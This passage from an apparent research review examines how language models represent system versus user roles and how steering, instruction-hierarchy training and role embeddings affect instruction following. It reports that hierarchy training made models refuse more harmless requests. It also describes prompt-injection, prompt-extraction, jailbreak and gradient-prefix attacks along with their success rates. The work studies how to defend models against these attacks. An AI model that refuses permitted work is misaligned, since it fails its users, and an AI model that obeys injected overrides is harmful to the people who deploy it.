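Attention boosting changes the weights αₜ instead of the values. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, describe a method called SpotLight, in which a user marks part of the prompt and sets the share of attention it should receive. If the marked text falls short of that share in a head, SpotLight adds this bias to each of its tokens' attention scores:

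bias = log(target share / current share)

Suppose an instruction receives 2% of a head's attention and the target is 10%. The bias multiplies the instruction's weight by 5. The head then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so the instruction ends up with 9.3%. An instruction that already receives 50% gets no boost.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use the same bias B everywhere, however much attention the instruction already receives. With a multiplier of 5, their method, InstABoost, would raise a 50% share to 83%. They model a prompt as a set of rules, of which m come from the instruction and k from competing text. In this model, boosting increases the influence that the competing text needs in order to override the instruction by a factor of roughly:

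(m · exp(B) + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and a multiplier of 5, that factor is 2. The model also predicts that too strong a boost will take too much attention away from useful context. Guardieiro and colleagues saw this with SpotLight when they told Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it to define art. With a target share of 0.2, Llama gave a sad definition, but with 0.4 it described its sadness and ignored the question. V-Steer instead scales a token's values, which leaves the other tokens' contributions in that head unchanged.

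In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, SpotLight improved all seven models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B followed every instruction in 51% of prompts, up from 42%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports a smaller gain on the same model, from 73.5% to 76.3%, with the same target share of 0.1. A target of 0.3 lowered the score to 59.7%. Both teams rewrote the prompts to separate tasks from instructions, but their baselines differed widely, which suggests that SpotLight's gain depends heavily on the setup.

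InstABoost raised Llama-3-8B's success rate from 69% to 88% on tasks that asked it to express an emotion, and from 86% to 92.5% on tasks that asked it to adopt an AI persona. On jailbreak tasks, which try to make a model answer harmful requests, it raised the success rate from 0 to 59%. The jailbreak gain is poor evidence that the instruction became more influential, because adding a random vector to the model's activations produced a success rate of 82.5%.

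Kang and Kim ran a more useful control. Their method scales the keys of an instruction and rejects any word to which the unedited model gives too low a probability. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average IFEval score from 77.5% to 81.8%. Scaling the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens instead gave 79.2%, so roughly 1.7 of the 4.3 points may not depend on scaling the instruction in particular. However, the random tokens could include parts of the instruction, which would inflate the control's score.

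On Geng and colleagues' conflicting instructions, Zeng and colleagues' version of attention steering scored 58 to 79% on Llama-3.1-8B, lower than V-Steer in every setting. Kang and Kim found that scaling keys worked better than scaling values. But Kang and Kim's tests had no competing instruction to suppress, so the two comparisons don't show which approach is better in general.

### Who chooses the text to favour

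These results show that information from the system text is available when the model writes its answer, and that amplifying this information can control the answer. They don't show that the model uses a role signal, because in each method a person or program chooses which text to favour. V-Simple, for example, uses the markers in the chat template to find the system message and then edits its values, so the model doesn't need to identify the role itself.

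V-Steer also works on two constraints inside one user message. Zeng and colleagues took Geng and colleagues' social cues and boosted the side that models tend to favour less. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with the CEO's constraint fell from 42.1% to 14.9% when they boosted the intern's. Compliance also fell from 47.5% to 19.2% for the constraint attributed to *Nature*, and from 44.3% to 13.0% for the majority's. The figures cover only the suppressed side, so some of these replies may have followed neither constraint, but the method clearly changed the balance between two texts with the same role.

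The labels in the IHEval tests matched message roles even less closely. For rule-following conflicts, the boosted text included the user's description of the task as well as the system message. For task-execution conflicts, such as extracting information from a passage, it included the entire final user message, including the conflicting instruction. V-Steer still raised the extraction score from 21.8% to 51.6%, which can't be due to weakening the user's conflicting instruction.

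An automatic version, V-Auto, comes closer to using the model's own signals. It groups the heads in one layer by where they attend and finds the stretch of text each group attends to most. But it then boosts whichever stretch overlaps more with the system message in the template. V-Auto reached 34.2% compliance on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 82.9% for V-Simple, so the attention patterns did not reliably show even where the instructions were.

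Direct logit attribution could test for a role effect without any boosting. Researchers could keep "Answer in Khmer" at the same position, change only its role tag, and measure how much the instruction raises the score of a Khmer opening relative to a French one. If the system tag increased that difference, the same words would be affecting the answer differently because of their role. Blocking attention from the answer to the tag would then show whether information about the role reaches the answer directly from the tag or through the words of the instruction.

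## Training and encoding that make the system role more distinct

If models follow system prompts partly because they represent the system role, making that role easier to recognise should raise compliance. Developers have tried to do this by training models on conflicts between messages. Other researchers have changed how the input marks each token's role. This is a better experiment because they know exactly what signal they added and can remove it.

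### Training on conflicts

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages with different priority levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. The resulting model was 63% better at defending against attempts to extract the system prompt than a model fine-tuned without these examples, and up to 34% better at resisting kinds of attack left out of the training data. It also refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such refusals.

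OpenAI's later work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own replies instead of giving it replies to copy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) put a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, in a higher-ranked message and wrote a program to check whether the reply obeyed it. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, testing its drafts against the current version of GPT-5-Mini throughout training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The success rate of human attackers who could revise their attempts fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%. Science and maths scores held steady, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat fell from 71% to 66%.

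The gains depended on which roles were in conflict. On conversations collected from human attacks on earlier models, the success rate rose from 84% to 95% when the system message conflicted with the user message, and from 83% to 95% when the developer message conflicted with the user message. It stayed at 86% when the system and developer messages conflicted. A clearer signal for the system role should have helped there too, so the model may mainly have learned to resist user text. Alternatively, the training data may have contained few conflicts between system and developer messages.

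Models still have difficulty with finer rankings of authority. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models in April 2026 were right only about 40% of the time on a benchmark with up to 12 levels.

### Better behaviour without a better role signal

Hierarchy training can improve these scores without changing how a model represents roles. In both OpenAI projects, the attacks in the training data appeared only in lower-ranked messages. A model that learned to resist anything that sounds like an attack would therefore do as well in training as one that checked where the text came from.

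Refusing more often also raises robustness scores. When Guo and colleagues left out the training examples that penalise needless refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. In those examples, the higher-ranked message permits something that usually looks forbidden, for instance by stating that a password is not confidential. They teach the model to read what that message says, but the model can succeed on them without identifying the message's rank.

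Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether this kind of training makes behaviour depend more on role. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built according to Wallace and colleagues' framework. They wrote system prompts that told the model to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence telling it to ignore those constraints. They put this sentence either in the user message or at the end of the system message. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

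Training had almost removed the effect of role on this behaviour, but it did not necessarily weaken the role signal inside the model. The model may still have represented the sentence's source correctly and rejected the sentence wherever it appeared. It is also not clearly wrong for the model to refuse when the sentence is in the system message, because that message then contradicts itself.

### Two shortcuts for recognising system text

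To study role learning without attack phrases, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. For example, the system message told the model to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical".

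The fine-tuned model withstood 90% of the attacks in one test set, up from 10%, but only 33% in two others. In one failure, the system message told the model to grant access only if the user gave a certain phrase. The user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted", and the model replied "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in the training data, so the model may have treated the user's request as a privileged instruction.

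Wang and colleagues tested whether the model relied on role by swapping the contents of the system and user messages. The replies hardly changed, although a model that relied on role should have switched to the other task. They then added swapped examples to the training data, so that each type of task appeared in both roles. Resistance to prompt extraction rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to attempts to gain access from 33% to 72%.

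The retrained model still relied on position. It became much more likely to obey the user's attack when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main system instruction. The same sentences did less harm when they came after the instruction. In a simplified test where the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% as soon as Wang and colleagues inserted text before the instruction.

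The inserted sentences add content as well as distance, so they ran two further tests. One inserted empty tokens, such as line breaks, before the instruction. The other changed only the instruction's position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system text as an instruction as that text moved further from the start. The second test is strong evidence that position itself matters, because the words and role tags stayed the same. Ye and colleagues linked this shortcut of relying on position to the fall in Systemness at later positions in gpt-oss-20b, though the two studies used different models.

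### A gap between the roles

More varied training data can remove a known shortcut, but the model may simply find another. Wang and colleagues therefore strengthened a cue that always separates the roles. They fine-tuned models with a gap of d in the position IDs between the system and user text:

- system token: position′ = position
- user token: position′ = position + d

Order and spacing within each message stay the same. The table shows resistance to attack after training on the original 2,300 examples, with d = 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. In the middle column, training also adjusted the vectors of the message-header tokens.

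| Model and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stronger header tokens | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summarisation trick | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, "ignore" attacks | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, prompt extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, gaining access | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, prompt extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, gaining access | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against prompt extraction, while strengthening the header tokens did little. The gap also reduced the harm from text inserted before the instruction. Performance fell only slightly on the measures used, with accuracy on ordinary password checks going from 98% to 96 or 97% on Llama and staying at 100% on Gemma. Wang and colleagues do not report running the trained models without the gap, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on keeping it after training.

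### Writing the role into every token

In an ordinary model, the word "translate" enters the first layer as the same vector whether the developer or the user wrote it. Three designs change this. All three need software outside the model to label each token's role, and further training so the model learns to use the label.

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, adds a learned vector for the role:

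e = E[x] + s(r)

Here E[x] is the usual vector for token x, and s(r) is the vector for role r, which can be system, user, data or output. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on the same examples with and without s(r). For Llama-2-13B trained on harmless examples, adding s(r) raised the share of injected instructions that failed from 50.6% to 66.4%. The score on AlpacaEval, which uses another model to judge general answer quality, fell only from 72.7% to 72.1%. On a second benchmark, the AlpacaEval score rose by as much as 4.1 points.

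The vector helped only in models that also had special tokens between the segments, and the 66.4% comes from such models. Over a wider set of 17 attacks, adding ISE to models with these tokens raised robustness from 24.8% to 51.0%. Adding it to models with plain text labels instead made almost no difference (24.8% and 24.5%). Evidently, a model can receive a role signal on every token and make little use of it.

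Some of ISE's gains also can't come from telling two roles apart. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the injected command and the genuine request were both in the user message, so they had the same role vector, yet ISE still raised robustness from 47.3% to 69.9%. ISE may help the model detect attacks that fake the start of a new message, because the role vector doesn't change at the fake boundary, but that wouldn't explain resistance to a plain added command.

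Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees:

- instruction token: e = E[x]
- data token: e = R · E[x], where R turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) into (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation has no learned parameters, and it puts each data vector at right angles to the instruction vector for the same word. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on harmless examples. The comparison models used unrotated vectors, with special tokens around each block and a prompt explaining which block held instructions and which held data.

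To measure separation, they inserted an extra command into either the instruction or the data. The separation score is the share of commands that the model ignored in the data, out of those it obeyed in the instruction. The last two columns show how often the model obeyed the command when it was in the instruction, as it should.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Obeyed in instruction, ordinary | Obeyed in instruction, ASIDE |
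|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

In these four models, ASIDE improved separation without reducing how often the model followed genuine instructions. It did reduce this in the other two. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but the share of commands in the instruction that it followed fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. A model that becomes less likely to follow any command will also follow fewer in the data, so part of that gain may not reflect separation. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on the same measure, far more than sampling error would explain, though Zverev and colleagues count Mistral as the only exception. AlpacaEval scores changed by less than 3 points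 in all six models.

Of these experiments, the tests of direct attacks come closest to using a system prompt, because they treated the rule as an instruction and the user's message as data. ASIDE lowered the attacks' average success rate by about 9 points on two benchmarks and 3 on another, and made no difference on the fourth.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the input fades in later layers. Their method, AIR, adds a learned vector before every layer ℓ, and once more after the last:

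h′ = h + s(ℓ, r)

This uses the steering formula with a separate direction for each layer and role, but trains the model and the directions together. For Llama-3.1-8B, it adds about 0.4 million parameters, or 0.005% of the total. Kariyappa and Suh trained matching models with special tokens, ISE or AIR, using either ordinary fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. All the models resisted nearly every hand-written attack. They differed when an attacker with access to the weights searched for a 100-token prefix that would make the model write "hacked!". The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

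| Model and training | Special tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every row, and the models mostly kept their general ability, apart from a 4.2% loss on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning. The result is weaker evidence about everyday compliance. A search over tokens may find some that offset a role vector added at the input, while vectors added again at each layer are harder to offset, so AIR could be more robust to this attack without changing how the model handles ordinary conflicts between instructions. In these tests, system and user instructions had the same privilege level and shared one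 vector, so the experiment can't show an effect of the system role.

### Reading the added signal inside the model

Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to separate instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. In half of their prompts, they replaced the data with a random instruction so that the wording would not reveal the role. With both ASIDE and ISE, the probes were 100% accurate at the input, which was inevitable because the experimenters put the signal there. The later layers are more informative. Accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest of the designs throughout the network, while accuracy with ISE fell to about the level of the ordinary model, which supports Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion for ISE.

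They also trained a probe to detect whether text is an instruction and applied it to prompts with a command hidden in the data. The instruction feature was active on 39% of the hidden command's tokens in the ordinary model and 15% in the ASIDE model. However, the ASIDE probe may partly detect the rotation itself, because its non-instruction training examples were rotated. The lower figure therefore may not mean that rotation stops the model from representing the command as an instruction.

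### Switching the signal off

Their next experiment avoids this problem because it measures behaviour. They used the same trained ASIDE model and text, but gave the hidden command unrotated vectors, as if it were part of the instruction. The model obeyed the command almost twice as often. The encoding of those tokens therefore causally affects whether the model follows them.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on ISE by giving data tokens the user vector. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B resisted a simple injected command after training on three datasets.

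| Training data | No ISE | ISE, correct labels | ISE, data labelled as user text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 64.4% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| With more system prompts | 61.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| With attacks as well | 83.7% | 87.0% | 76.9% |

On the first two datasets, the wrong label removed only about a third of the gain. Much of that training data did not separate user text from data, so the user vector may not have been a strong sign that the model should obey. On the third dataset, the wrong label made the model less robust than the one without ISE. A model trained with role vectors may rely less on other cues, so a wrong vector could leave it less robust than a model trained without them.

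In the same study, Wu and colleagues also edited a system-role signal without changing the text or tags, which few studies have done. When they gave the system prompt's tokens the user vector instead of the system vector, AlpacaEval scores fell by 12 to 15 points, more than when they left out the system prompt altogether. These models clearly use the system vector. But the system prompt was generic and did not conflict with the user's request, so the drop in quality doesn't show whether the vector gives system instructions their authority. Testing that would require repeating the swap with conflicting instructions, such as "Answer in Khmer" in the system message and a demand for French from the user.

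### From retrained models to ordinary ones

These experiments have an advantage over steering with a probe's direction. The role vector in ISE and the rotation in ASIDE depend only on the label, not on style or position, so if switching the label changes behaviour, the vector or rotation must be the cause.

They show that a model can learn to use such a signal. Ordinary chat models receive no role label on each word, so they may represent the role differently, or the role may affect their answers through a different mechanism. ASIDE's rotation in particular is unlikely to resemble anything that chat training produces. A learned vector is a closer match because it is a single direction, like those that role probes are used to find.

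To measure how close the match is, researchers could add ISE to an existing chat model, train it, and compare s(system) − s(user) with the direction that a role probe uses to separate system from user text in the original model. They could then add the learned difference to the system text in the original model, without retraining, to test whether that model already responds to it. If compliance rose, and random directions of the same size had no such effect, the added signal would probably be using a pathway that ordinary chat training had already built.
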